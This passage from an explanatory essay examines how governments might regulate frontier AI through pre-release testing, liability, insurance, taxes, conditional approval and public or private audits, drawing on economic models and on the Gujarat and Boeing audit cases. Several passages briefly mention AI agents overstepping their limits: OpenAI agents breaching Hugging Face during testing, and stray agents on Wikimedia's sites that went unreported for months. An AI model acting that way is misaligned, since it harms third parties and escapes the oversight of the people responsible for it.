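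The calculation also leaves out the expense of the test and the benefits lost while waiting for the result. If these total 2 units, testing is still worthwhile at 5 per cent, where it leaves a gain of 0.55. At 20 per cent, refusing the release outright would be better than testing. A slow or expensive test can therefore favour the cautious side even if it never flags anything.

A test also has no value unless somebody acts on the result. Suppose the developer would bear only 10 of the 100 units lost in a disaster. At a 5 per cent chance of disaster, it would expect to gain 4.6 from releasing a flagged model, even though society would lose almost 20. A developer that considered only its own gains and losses would ignore the warning. The information becomes useful if a government can block the release, make the developer pay for more of the harm, or at least warn the people in danger. Even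 if the release goes ahead, a hospital that learns what the model can do may strengthen its defences and suffer less harm.

### Building capacity before the danger is clear

Governments need staff and equipment to test AI systems. If a testing office takes three years to set up, and strong evidence of danger appears only one year before the danger itself, a government that waits for the evidence will have its office ready two years after the danger arrives. Winter and Bullock base their case for "radical optionality" on this difference in timing. They want governments to prepare to regulate without yet deciding how strictly.

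Their list includes reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, secure ways for allied governments to share information, and the capacity to test models before release. They also want legal definitions that regulators can update quickly, and voluntary standards for protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Like Arrow and Fisher's idea, this keeps the government's options open, but it does so by building something instead of leaving something alone.

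In the numerical example, suppose that a government will know by next year whether the chance of severe harm is 1, 5 or 20 per cent, and that it now considers these equally likely. The ability to run the imperfect test would then be worth 0, 2.55 or 1.2 respectively, an average of 1.25. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.25 now for a testing office, even though there is a one-in-three chance that it will never use it. If the office does go unused, that would not prove the money was wasted.

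Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would burden AI companies only negligibly, so taxpayers would bear almost all of the cost. That is plausible for whistleblower protection and for reports on work that companies already do. It is less plausible for compulsory testing, which they also contemplate, because even a short delay is expensive for a company with close competitors. Regulators who can change definitions quickly can extend their own powers without a vote in the legislature. A government that gains powers to inspect and control may use them in ways their designers did not intend.

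They also write that if governments accept that transformative AI may arrive soon, virtually anything that even marginally improves the outcome will be worth its cost. This goes too far, for the same reason as the $10 trillion asteroid defence. A tiny improvement in the odds of a good outcome may justify a great deal of spending, but governments could spend the same money in other ways, some of which would improve the odds more. The case for building capacity is stronger when it rests on modest costs and on uses that do not depend on catastrophe, such as having an office that can examine dangerous models also investigate ordinary accidents.

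### Should people adopt AI more slowly or more quickly?

Economists have also asked how quickly society should adopt a technology while still learning about its dangers. Two of the best-known models seem to lead to opposite answers because they rest on different assumptions about where the learning comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In this model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, so that fewer sectors are stuck with the new technology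 if a disaster happens.

In their main example, the chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster starts at 20 per cent. If a disaster is going to happen, it occurs after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it afterwards. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, the best path spreads it to every sector in about 40 years, or almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

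In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because faster growth makes future output so valuable that a short delay sacrifices comparatively little. They show that the result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit. People who expect only modest harms can therefore accept the model and still favour faster adoption as AI improves. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts, since the starting probability is double the roughly 10 per cent that Acemoglu and Lensman took from a survey of AI experts.

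In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harms at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this as a simplification, on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if harms show up only when people use the technology. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so people learn nothing by delaying adoption.

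Under the earlier payoffs, AI brings 10 units a year if its harms are modest and loses 100 a year if they are severe. Suppose that the chance of severe harm is 10 per cent and that only two years matter. The expected value of a single year of use is 9 minus 10, a loss of 1. The best policy depends on how people learn whether the harms are severe and whether they can withdraw the technology.

| How people learn about harm | If they can withdraw the technology | If they cannot |
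|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Adopt fully now (worth 8, against 0 for waiting) | Adopt partly now (worth about 1, against 0 for waiting and a loss of 2 for full adoption) |
| From research, within a year | Wait (worth 9, against 8 for adopting now) | Wait (worth 9, against a loss of 2 for adopting now) |

If people can learn whether the technology is safe only by using it, and can withdraw it later, they should accept an expected loss of 1 in the first year to find out. In the second year they keep it only if it is safe, which gives an expected gain of 9 and a total of 8. If they wait, they learn nothing and face the same expected loss a year later. But if research can answer the question within the year, waiting gives them the same gain of 9 in the second year without the loss in the first.

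If people cannot withdraw a technology, adopting it fully and immediately is a bad idea, but some use may still be worthwhile. With these numbers, the best plan is to adopt 45 per cent in the first year and the rest in the second if no harm appears. Early users cannot escape any harm, but their experience may spare everyone else from it. Gans reaches the same general conclusion for people who are somewhat pessimistic about AI.

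Whether use has value as an experiment therefore depends on where the learning comes from. Even when the learning comes from the lab, the case for delay can depend on whether adoption is irreversible. If the chance of severe harm were as low as 5 per cent, waiting would be better only if adoption were permanent. Waiting would be worth 9.5, while adopting now would be worth 14 if people could withdraw the technology and 9 if they could not.

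### Which assumption fits AI?

AI fits both assumptions, depending on the harm. An evaluator can find out before release whether a model can break into a computer network. Gans's examples of harms that are hard to study in a laboratory involve human behaviour. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial but still change how people behave once millions use it. Students may lose motivation because AI does their assignments, or learn more because it teaches them, and a laboratory study may not show which effect is stronger over several years.

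Uses of AI also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. A school may find it hard to give up AI once its teachers and pupils depend on it. As a rough guide, models with dangerous abilities that a test could reveal should be tested before release, especially if the developer plans to publish them. For harms that appear only in use, people will learn more from a limited release that the developer can withdraw than from a pause. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an opinion article, recommends small experiments of this kind while people can still limit the damage.

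Both models treat research as safe, but OpenAI was still testing when it caused the harm in the Hugging Face breach. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities means letting it use them. Waiting for research is therefore better only if researchers can contain what they are studying.

Gans's case for speed also depends on somebody noticing the harm. In his model, full adoption is certain to reveal a severe harm by the end of the first period. But the public didn't hear about the stray agents on Wikimedia's sites for about five months. If companies keep accidents to themselves, a regulator may learn no more from a million users than from a hundred. A government that wants people to adopt AI quickly and learn from experience needs accident reports and the ability to get a harmful product withdrawn, so Gans's argument against delay also supports oversight after release.

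In both models, the right pace is the one that a planner who counted everyone's losses would choose. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt too quickly, and may do so in the wrong order. For instance, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then adopt the technology early when society would want them to be among the last. One remedy is to keep the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe elsewhere. Another is a tax in each sector equal to the expected damage that companies ignore. Both remedies require a regulator to know something about how much harm AI would do in different sectors, and setting the right tax requires knowing much more.

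## Why not rely on liability, taxes or insurance?

A tax requires the government to estimate harm in advance, whereas under liability a court measures the damage after it happens and orders the developer to pay. Developers who expect to be held liable have a reason to investigate the danger themselves. If this worked well enough, premise 3 would fail, and governments would need good courts more than auditors.

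### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that determine whether liability or safety rules control a danger better: who knows more about the danger, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

A developer usually knows more than any official about its own models and security, which is mostly a reason to prefer liability over regulation. If it has to pay for accidents, it can use that knowledge to choose the cheapest precautions, while a regulator might order the wrong ones. But a developer does not know everything its customers will do, and a regulator that collects accident reports from every company may notice a pattern that no single company can see. A developer's staff may also fail to share what they know, as happened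 at OpenAI before the breach of Hugging Face.

A large developer could easily compensate Hugging Face for staff time and new servers, but no developer could compensate the victims of a worldwide catastrophe.

Even small accidents may not lead to a successful lawsuit. If OpenAI had not traced the July attack to its own agents, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. Courts also usually require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If five developers' models are equally likely to have written a piece of malicious software, each has a 20 per cent chance of being the source, so the victim would lose against all five. Courts could instead make each developer pay a fifth of the damage. California's supreme court did something similar in 1980, when it let victims of a drug sold by many companies recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market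 shares. Such rules do not help when harm is spread thinly across many people, because most would not sue over a loss of $1.50 even if they noticed it.

Liability costs less to run than inspection because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors need salaries every year. This advantage matters less for frontier AI than for most dangers because there are so few developers. If inspecting each of five companies cost $20 million a year, the total would be $100 million a year. The inspections would pay for themselves if they prevented one $1 billion accident every ten years.

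Liability therefore suits accidents that victims can trace to a developer who can afford to pay for the damage, while rules suit other accidents. In a second article from the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell shows that liability may not reduce risk enough on its own, because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. Regulation alone may also fail to reduce risk to the right level, because regulators know too little about the risks, so it is generally better to use both.

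### Harm that a developer cannot pay for

Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and its new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $300 million safeguard would remove the danger. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying for society. But the developer can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, less than the safeguard costs. A developer that cared only about money would have to be worth at least $30 billion before it would buy the safeguard.

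Economists call a party "judgment-proof" when a court's judgment cannot make it pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such parties may take too little care and may take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to bear the whole loss.

The largest developers are much richer than the one in the example. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars and could pay $100 billion. But a company's market value depends largely on the profits investors expect, and a disaster on that scale might wipe out those profits just as victims filed their claims. A rich company can also place a dangerous project in a small subsidiary. One remedy Shavell discusses is making the parent company, or anyone else who controls the project, liable as well.

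The type of liability matters too. Under strict liability, a developer pays for whatever harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Suppose the $300 million safeguard only halves the danger. Under strict liability, the developer would still be liable for the other half, so the safeguard would save it $300 million in expected liability only if it were worth at least $60 billion. Under negligence, installing the safeguard would remove its liability altogether, so it would need to be worth only $30 billion. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence. But a court can apply that rule only if it knows what reasonable care is, and frontier AI has few settled standards of care, so the court would probably have to ask the kind of expert who audits AI companies.

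### Compulsory insurance and its alternatives

An insurer could pay for losses that the developer can't. A fair premium for full cover in the first example would be $1 billion, of which $900 million would pay for losses that the developer would otherwise leave to its victims. The developer has little reason to buy this policy voluntarily, so a government would have to require it.

With compulsory insurance, the developer would bear the whole expected cost of its model and would release it only if the model was worth more than that. If the insurer could verify the safeguard, it could cut the premium by $1 billion, and the developer would spend the $300 million to install it. Otherwise the premium would be the same with or without the safeguard, and the developer would no longer risk even its own $10 billion. In that case, Shavell warns, compulsory insurance can make companies less careful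 than they would be without it.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance could encourage safer AI, and cite commercial property as a precedent. When insurance became more expensive for buildings in disaster-prone areas, owners fitted new roofs to lower their premiums. An insurer can inspect a roof quite easily, but it is much harder to tell whether a developer's staff will respond properly to an alert at night. Shavell gives the similar example of how well a power company trains its reactor operators.

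Insurers also have limited money. Hurricane Katrina, perhaps their costliest disaster ever, cost them about $100 billion in today's prices, and many companies split the loss. American law has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957, but it also caps their liability. Tomei and colleagues suggest that insurers could pass the largest AI losses to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest until a specified disaster happens and then use the investors' money to cover the losses. That would increase the money available, but investors would still want to know how likely the disaster was.

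A government could instead require developers to have enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell calls such a requirement undiscriminating. A chemical plant might have an expected loss of $100,000 but a small chance of causing millions of dollars in damage. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could afford the expected loss. Similarly, a $100 billion minimum for AI developers would exclude the company in the example even if it had installed the safeguard, and would leave only a few very large companies in the field.

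A tax equal to the expected harm avoids this problem, because a developer worth $10 billion can afford a $1 billion tax. But the tax office has to know the chance of disaster. If it assumes 1 per cent and the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the tax is ten times too high. A court needs to know only the harm that actually happened, so *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) recommends using liability as fully as possible and adding a tax for harm that never leads to a lawsuit. If victims sued over 40 per cent of the harm, the tax would cover the other 60 per cent.

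### What insurers have done

Insurers have so far been more eager to exclude AI than to cover it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that major insurers were trying to exclude AI liabilities from companies' policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a part of Verisk that supplies standard policy wording to much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, insurers had asked for tools to manage this risk. Carrier Management (2026) reports that one of the exclusions, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.

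The American insurer Berkley introduced its own AI exclusion, which it calls "absolute". The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the standard clause to spread, but says cyber or property insurance may still cover some losses, for instance if an AI logistics system fails and interrupts a supply chain. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes the lawyer Alana McMullin, who has seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators to approve the clauses and expects rapid adoption in most kinds of policy. Insurers may not use the clauses they file, however, and Insurance Journal adds that it may not become clear how widely they are used until companies renew their policies.

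These exclusions are weak evidence that nobody can price the risk. Insurers set the premiums for older policies without AI in mind, so they have a reason to exclude AI losses and cover them separately even if they can price them. The law firm Fenwick draws a parallel with cyberattacks, which insurers first covered unintentionally under policies that did not mention them, then excluded, and later covered through separate cyber insurance. Some insurers have begun to sell AI cover too. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London backed a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays for certain losses if an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

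Such a policy is possible because Armilla can test the tool and the possible losses are limited. Insurers cannot test the danger frontier models pose to outsiders in the same way, and the possible losses are not limited. A premium for up to $25 million of cover would be almost the same whether the worst case was a loss of $100 million or $100 billion, because the insurer would pay at most $25 million. Even a thriving market in small policies would therefore provide little information about the chance of a catastrophe.

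Accidents are also harder to insure when many companies use the same model, which Tomei and colleagues mention as a source of failures that could spread across industries. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million claim. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, worth $100 million, and will very rarely face more than 20. But if all the companies use the same model and share a flaw that would affect them all at once, the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 claims, worth $10 billion. The expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer needs 50 to 100 times as much money in reserve.

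Insurers will also ignore harm that no policyholder has to pay for. The formula that Tomei and colleagues use for the value of an AI investment leaves out losses to outsiders unless someone adds them. Insurance can therefore strengthen liability but can't replace it.

### A developer that does not expect to pay

The judgment-proof problem disappears if a developer is rich enough, but a rich developer may sincerely believe that its model is harmless and will never lead to a claim. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) build a mathematical model around this kind of disagreement about risk in the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

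In their model, a single developer sells an AI system at the highest price that users will pay, so it collects the system's whole value to them, minus any harm they expect to suffer from their own use. Suppose this net private value is 1 per user. Each user also harms everyone, here 100 people and the developer. Society expects each additional user to harm each of them by 0.05, while the developer expects only 0.005.

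Without a tax, the developer counts only the harm it expects to suffer itself, so it releases the system if the net private value, v, is greater than d, the harm per person it expects, which is 0.005 per user. Society counts the harm to everyone, so it would release the system only if v were greater than (N + 1)s, where N is the number of other people affected and s is the harm per person that society expects. That total is 101 times 0.05, or 5.05 per user, so society would refuse.

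Suppose that the government taxes the developer for all the harm that the 100 people actually suffer, or that full liability has the same effect. If the developer shares society's beliefs, it expects to pay 5 per user and to suffer 0.05 itself. Its total expected loss is also 5.05 per user, so it does not release the system. The tax has aligned its interests with society's. But a developer that expects one tenth of the harm also expects one tenth of the tax, so it releases the system.

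| Who decides | Expected cost per user | Decision if the value is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 5.05 | Refuse |
| Untaxed developer | 0.005 | Release |
| Taxed developer that shares society's beliefs | 5.05 | Refuse |
| Taxed developer that is more optimistic | 0.505 | Release |

A higher tax would help only if the government knew how optimistic each developer was. Charging twice the harm would raise this developer's expected cost to 1.005 and stop the release. But a developer that expected no harm would still go ahead, and the double tax would block some systems that are worth releasing. If a developer and society agreed that the harm was 0.006 per person, the total cost would be 0.606 and the release would be worthwhile, but the double tax would raise the developer's cost to 1.206 and stop it.

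The government could also charge the 5 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer would then refuse, no matter how optimistic it was. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that an advance tax can lead to the right final decision, if necessary by taking all the revenue from a system that the regulator wants withdrawn. But the tax leads to the wrong amount of testing before that decision.

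Suppose that society's estimate of 0.05 means a 5 per cent chance that each user causes each person a harm of 1, and a 95 per cent chance of no harm. If a limited trial revealed which was true, society could allow the release only after a good result and gain 0.95 per user on average. Refusing outright would gain nothing, and immediate release would lose 4.05 per user. The trial also exposes outsiders to danger, so it should be no larger than necessary. An optimistic developer puts the chance of a good result at 99.5 per cent, so it values the trial more and tests on too many people. The regulator could correct this with a tax adjusted to the developer's beliefs, but the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

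This error may be small. If the chance of learning the truth rises with the square root of the number of people in the trial, the optimistic developer would test on only about a tenth more people than society wants. But if society thought the system had an even chance of being dangerous, the trial would be about four times too large. The theorem proves that ordinary taxes fall short of the best outcome, but they sometimes come close.

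Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. When the expected harm is high, the regulator limits the first release to a set number of users. After studying the results, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because any developer more optimistic than the regulator will sell as many licences as the limit allows. The rule also works when the developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. A developer cannot withdraw a downloadable model, however, so the regulator still has to permit or ban it at the start.

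### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

A developer may run a limited trial even if no regulator orders one. Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented their model, many people found this implausible. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave only a restricted group access to its model Claude Mythos. Guerreiro and colleagues interpret this as the kind of private testing their model predicts.

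In the model, an untaxed developer holds back only if it expects to suffer more from the external harm than it would earn from another user. A real developer may have other reasons to hold back that the model omits, such as protecting its reputation or giving defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. The example shows that voluntary testing happens, but not that Anthropic chose the trial society would have chosen, or that a competitor in a hurry would do the same.

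### Whose estimate should count?

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. This makes it much easier for regulatory approval to rank best, because the regulator makes the decision and they assume its estimate is correct. If the developer is right about the harm, the true cost is 0.505 per user, and society loses 0.495 for every user the regulator turns away.

They also assume that developers are never more worried than society. That is plausible as a general tendency, since people who expect a technology to cause a disaster are less likely to build it. But OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic both put their names to Chan and colleagues' warning about an intelligence explosion. Regulators also have biases. An official who approves a harmful model will probably be blamed, while few people will notice the benefits lost when an official rejects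 a good one. A government that wants its own companies to win the AI race may have the opposite bias, and its regulator might approve models that worry even their developers.

A trial can be justified even if the regulator's estimate is probably wrong. During the trial, the loss per user is 0.495 from holding the system back if the developer's estimate is correct, and 4.05 from releasing it if the regulator's is. Anyone who gives the regulator's estimate more than about an 11 per cent chance of being correct should therefore prefer to wait for the results. A permanent refusal based on the same estimate would be much harder to defend, because nobody would find out which estimate was right.

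Compulsory insurance would replace the developer's estimate of the danger with the insurer's. An insurer that shared society's beliefs would charge 5 per user, and the developer would refuse to release the system however safe it thought it was. Guerreiro and colleagues count compulsory insurance among the measures that work better than damages when liability is limited. But developers would look for the cheapest policy, which would come from the insurer that most underestimated the danger.

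### Making developers pay for near misses

Defenders of liability can reply that courts should adapt to these problems. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. The developer would then pay for catastrophic risk while it still had money and its victims could still sue. Weil would also make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, and require them to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous.

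The judgment-proof developer in the earlier example would leave its victims with an expected loss of $900 million. Suppose that without the safeguard, the developer also has a 30 per cent chance of causing a small accident. If a court would make it pay $3 billion for that accident, its expected payments rise by $900 million to the full $1 billion of expected loss. It would then buy the $300 million safeguard, as long as the safeguard also prevents the small accidents.

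If the chance of a small accident were only 5 per cent, the award would have to be $18 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil's method therefore depends on similar small accidents being much more common than catastrophes, and it would not work for a danger that appeared without warning. Where near misses are common, it has an advantage over ordinary liability, because a developer that dismisses talk of catastrophe may still expect small accidents.

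Courts would struggle to set the award. In a case like the breach of Hugging Face, a judge would have to estimate how likely the same carelessness was to end in disaster, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. The US Constitution also limits punitive awards. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the actual damage would be acceptable. If the accident had done $10 million of damage, a $3 billion award would be 300 times as large. Courts may consider the harm that could have happened, which leaves some room for Weil's proposal, but a judge might be reluctant to do so on the basis of a guess.

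An award of that size would also give companies a strong reason to hide accidents. Punitive damages for near misses would therefore work only if companies had to report them and someone checked the reports.

Economists have also begun to study how liability affects the development of safer AI. Chen and Hua's "Product Safety in the Age of AI" (2026) considers AI autonomy, research and liability together, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as work on designing liability for catastrophic risks. Better liability rules could reduce some of the problems above, but a court would still have to establish what happened and who caused it.

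### What each tool needs to know

Courts, insurers and tax offices can deal with part of the problem, but each needs information that AI developers hold or that nobody has yet collected.

| Tool | Where it works best | What it needs from audits or reports |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Accidents that victims can trace and the developer can afford | Preserved records of what the model did, and a standard of reasonable care |
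| Punitive damages | Catastrophes with frequent near misses | Honest accident reports, and evidence of how badly each accident could have ended |
| Compulsory insurance | Losses too large for the developer but small enough for insurers | Proof that the safeguards exist and work |
| Tax on expected harm | Small harms that are too widespread for lawsuits | Measurements of the average harm per use |
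| Testing, then conditional approval | Dangers that appear in a limited trial of a model that the developer can withdraw | Trial results that the developer cannot select or rewrite |

Liability deserves the largest role for ordinary accidents. It compensates victims, which safety rules alone do not, and it gives developers a reason to guard against dangers that no regulator has thought of. It is least useful for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. Insurance makes liability work for somewhat larger losses, up to what insurers can pay. Beyond that, only measures taken before the disaster can help, and these depend most on checking what developers do.

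A court can order a developer to hand over its records once a case has begun, but by then the records may be gone. An insurer can make inspection a condition of cover and hire its own inspectors. Private inspectors could therefore do some of the checking that these tools require.

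## Who should audit: public bodies or private firms?

If private firms can do some of the auditing, a government has to decide how much to leave to them and on what terms. Private firms can hire specialists quickly, but their obvious customers are the developers they would be auditing. Public bodies don't depend on developers' goodwill for their income, but they recruit slowly and may lack rare skills. The best direct evidence comes from polluting factories in India, where private auditors became much more honest once the factories no longer chose or paid them.

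### Nine industries compared

Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in how other industries divide the work of auditing. They studied audits of civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, companies' accounts, securities ratings and large online platforms, as well as cybersecurity audits at nuclear power plants, defence contractors and electricity grids. The rules for online platforms are European and the rest are American. For each industry, they asked who develops the audit methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They distinguished four types of auditor.

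| Auditor | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Does not need the company's favour, and can demand access | Cannot expand quickly, and may lack rare skills |
| Private auditor that a public body appoints | Has specialist skills and fewer conflicts of interest | Appointment takes time, and the auditor may sell the company other services |
| Private auditor that the company chooses | Belongs to a market that can grow with demand | Has a reason to be lenient, to win repeat business |
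| The company's own staff | Know the product and can see everything | Share the company's interest in low costs and quick releases |

They then rated each industry low, medium or high on seven conditions that might explain who audits it. Most of these conditions are hard to measure directly, so they used proxies. Nuclear cybersecurity and radio devices are near opposite ends of the range.

| Condition | Proxy | Nuclear cybersecurity | Radio devices |
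|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the international standards, and the share still being written | Medium | Low |
| Potential for externalities | Impact and likelihood of an accident in the UK's National Risk Register | High ("catastrophic") | Low (no accident listed) |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Medium | Medium |
| Sensitivity of information | Strictest secrecy rules for the product | High | High |
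| Rarity of skills | Typical salary | Medium ($122,000) | Low ($108,000) |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index, the sum of companies' squared percentage market shares | High (1,500) | Low (557) |
| Public attention | Google News results over five years | High (43 million) | Low (40,000) |

An attack on a nuclear power plant could cause a catastrophe, and there are few enough operators for officials to inspect them all. The regulator therefore judges the evidence itself after collecting it with the plant's staff. Radio devices are far more numerous and varied, and a faulty one seldom does much harm. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence about them, and public bodies only supervise the auditors. Both kinds of audit involve sensitive information, so the need for secrecy alone does not lead governments to do the audits themselves.

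From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure for deciding who should audit:

1. Decide how critical the audit is, which depends on the first four conditions in the table. If it is critical, the auditor has to be independent of the company. A company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risk well and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. A large number of audits favours private firms.
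3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

### What they recommend for AI

One proposal would have public bodies take a direct part in AI tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information and require white-box access (the ability to examine a model's internal workings) or something close to it. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen might meet all three conditions, and its results could help an attacker. Few companies can afford to train such models, so even a slow public body might keep up with them.

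They would leave other audits to private firms under public supervision. These include governance audits, which check whether a company follows proper procedures for managing risk, and most security audits. Private firms would also run simple benchmarks, in which an auditor puts standard questions to a model and scores the answers. The public body would accredit the auditors and penalise poor work.

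This division need not be permanent. In several of the industries, officials learned enough from their access to companies to write clearer standards, and private auditors later took over some of the work. A government could similarly start by testing dangerous abilities itself, then hand the tests that become routine to private auditors.

### How much nine cases can show

The study shows an association between critical risks and public auditing, but it does not measure whether public auditing works better. The table below lists the industries from most to least public involvement, in the order Stein and colleagues give. Each industry's score is the average of their four criticality ratings, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

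| Industry | Criticality score |
|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.5 |
| Civil aircraft | 2.5 |
| Medical software | 2.25 |
| Large online platforms | 1.75 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.75 |
| Cybersecurity of electricity grids | 2 |
| Radio devices | 1.75 |
| Companies' accounts | 1.5 |
| Securities ratings | 1.5 |

Electricity grids are the clearest exception. Their failure counts as "catastrophic", yet the regulator only helps to develop the standards. Two ratings also don't follow the study's own thresholds. Radio devices are rated low on uncertainty, but they have about 5,000 pages of relevant standards, which is too many for that rating. Medical software is rated high on externalities, but the accident used as its proxy has a "limited" impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent in the risk register, so the rating should be low. With both ratings corrected, medical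 software would score 1.75 and radio devices 2, although public bodies do much more of the auditing for medical software. Because there are only nine cases, these two changes noticeably weaken the pattern.

Causation could also run the other way, since a government that inspects an industry closely may classify more of what it finds. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that history and politics also shape these arrangements.

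The largest difficulty is that they call the criticality of advanced AI "unclear". Across all seven conditions, they give it an average between 1.7 and 2.86. The low end is close to the score for securities ratings (1.5), and the high end is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity (2.66). The recommendation therefore depends on a judgement about AI that the comparison cannot supply. The comparison does offer a sensible reason for public involvement where a mistake could be disastrous and the evidence has to stay secret.

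### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The state of Gujarat in western India required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

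Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59 per cent actually did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both arrangements were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people.

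The researchers changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. They also compared two ways of using private auditors, not private auditors with public ones. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another experiment with the same regulator, in which Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate at which officials inspected a random group of factories. Compliance improved only slightly. The researchers think this was because the extra visits were made at random, whereas officials normally used their judgement to find the worst polluters. More public inspection may therefore achieve little unless inspectors can tell which firms to inspect.

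Factory auditors are easier to check than AI auditors. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second AI auditor who used a different scoring rule might honestly reach a very different result, as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Repeat tests will expose dishonest AI auditors only if both auditors have to use the same method.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes an arrangement for AI audits that resembles the reform in Gujarat. A law would require companies to pay into a common fund, and an administrator independent of both companies and auditors would choose and pay the auditor for each job. Part of the fund would pay for repeat audits, which neither the companies nor the original auditors could veto.

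Private audits of AI could fail the way credit ratings did before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on them until the housing market collapsed. The American government had officially recognised these agencies, so official recognition does not by itself make an auditor independent.

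### When a regulator delegates too much

Aircraft rank second for public involvement in the study, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. An automatic system on Boeing's 737 Max could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

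A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated and concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much, that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the system, and that its employees acting for the FAA had conflicts of interest. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded with a law that gave the FAA more control over who acts for it.

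The FAA was still legally responsible for approving the 737 Max, but it did not know enough about the system to do so properly. A public auditor of AI could be in the same position if the developer's staff chose the evidence it saw. Stein and colleagues suggest that teams for difficult tests might combine officials, outside experts and senior people from the developer. Given the FAA's experience, it would be wise to let the developer's people explain the evidence but leave the rest of the team to judge it.

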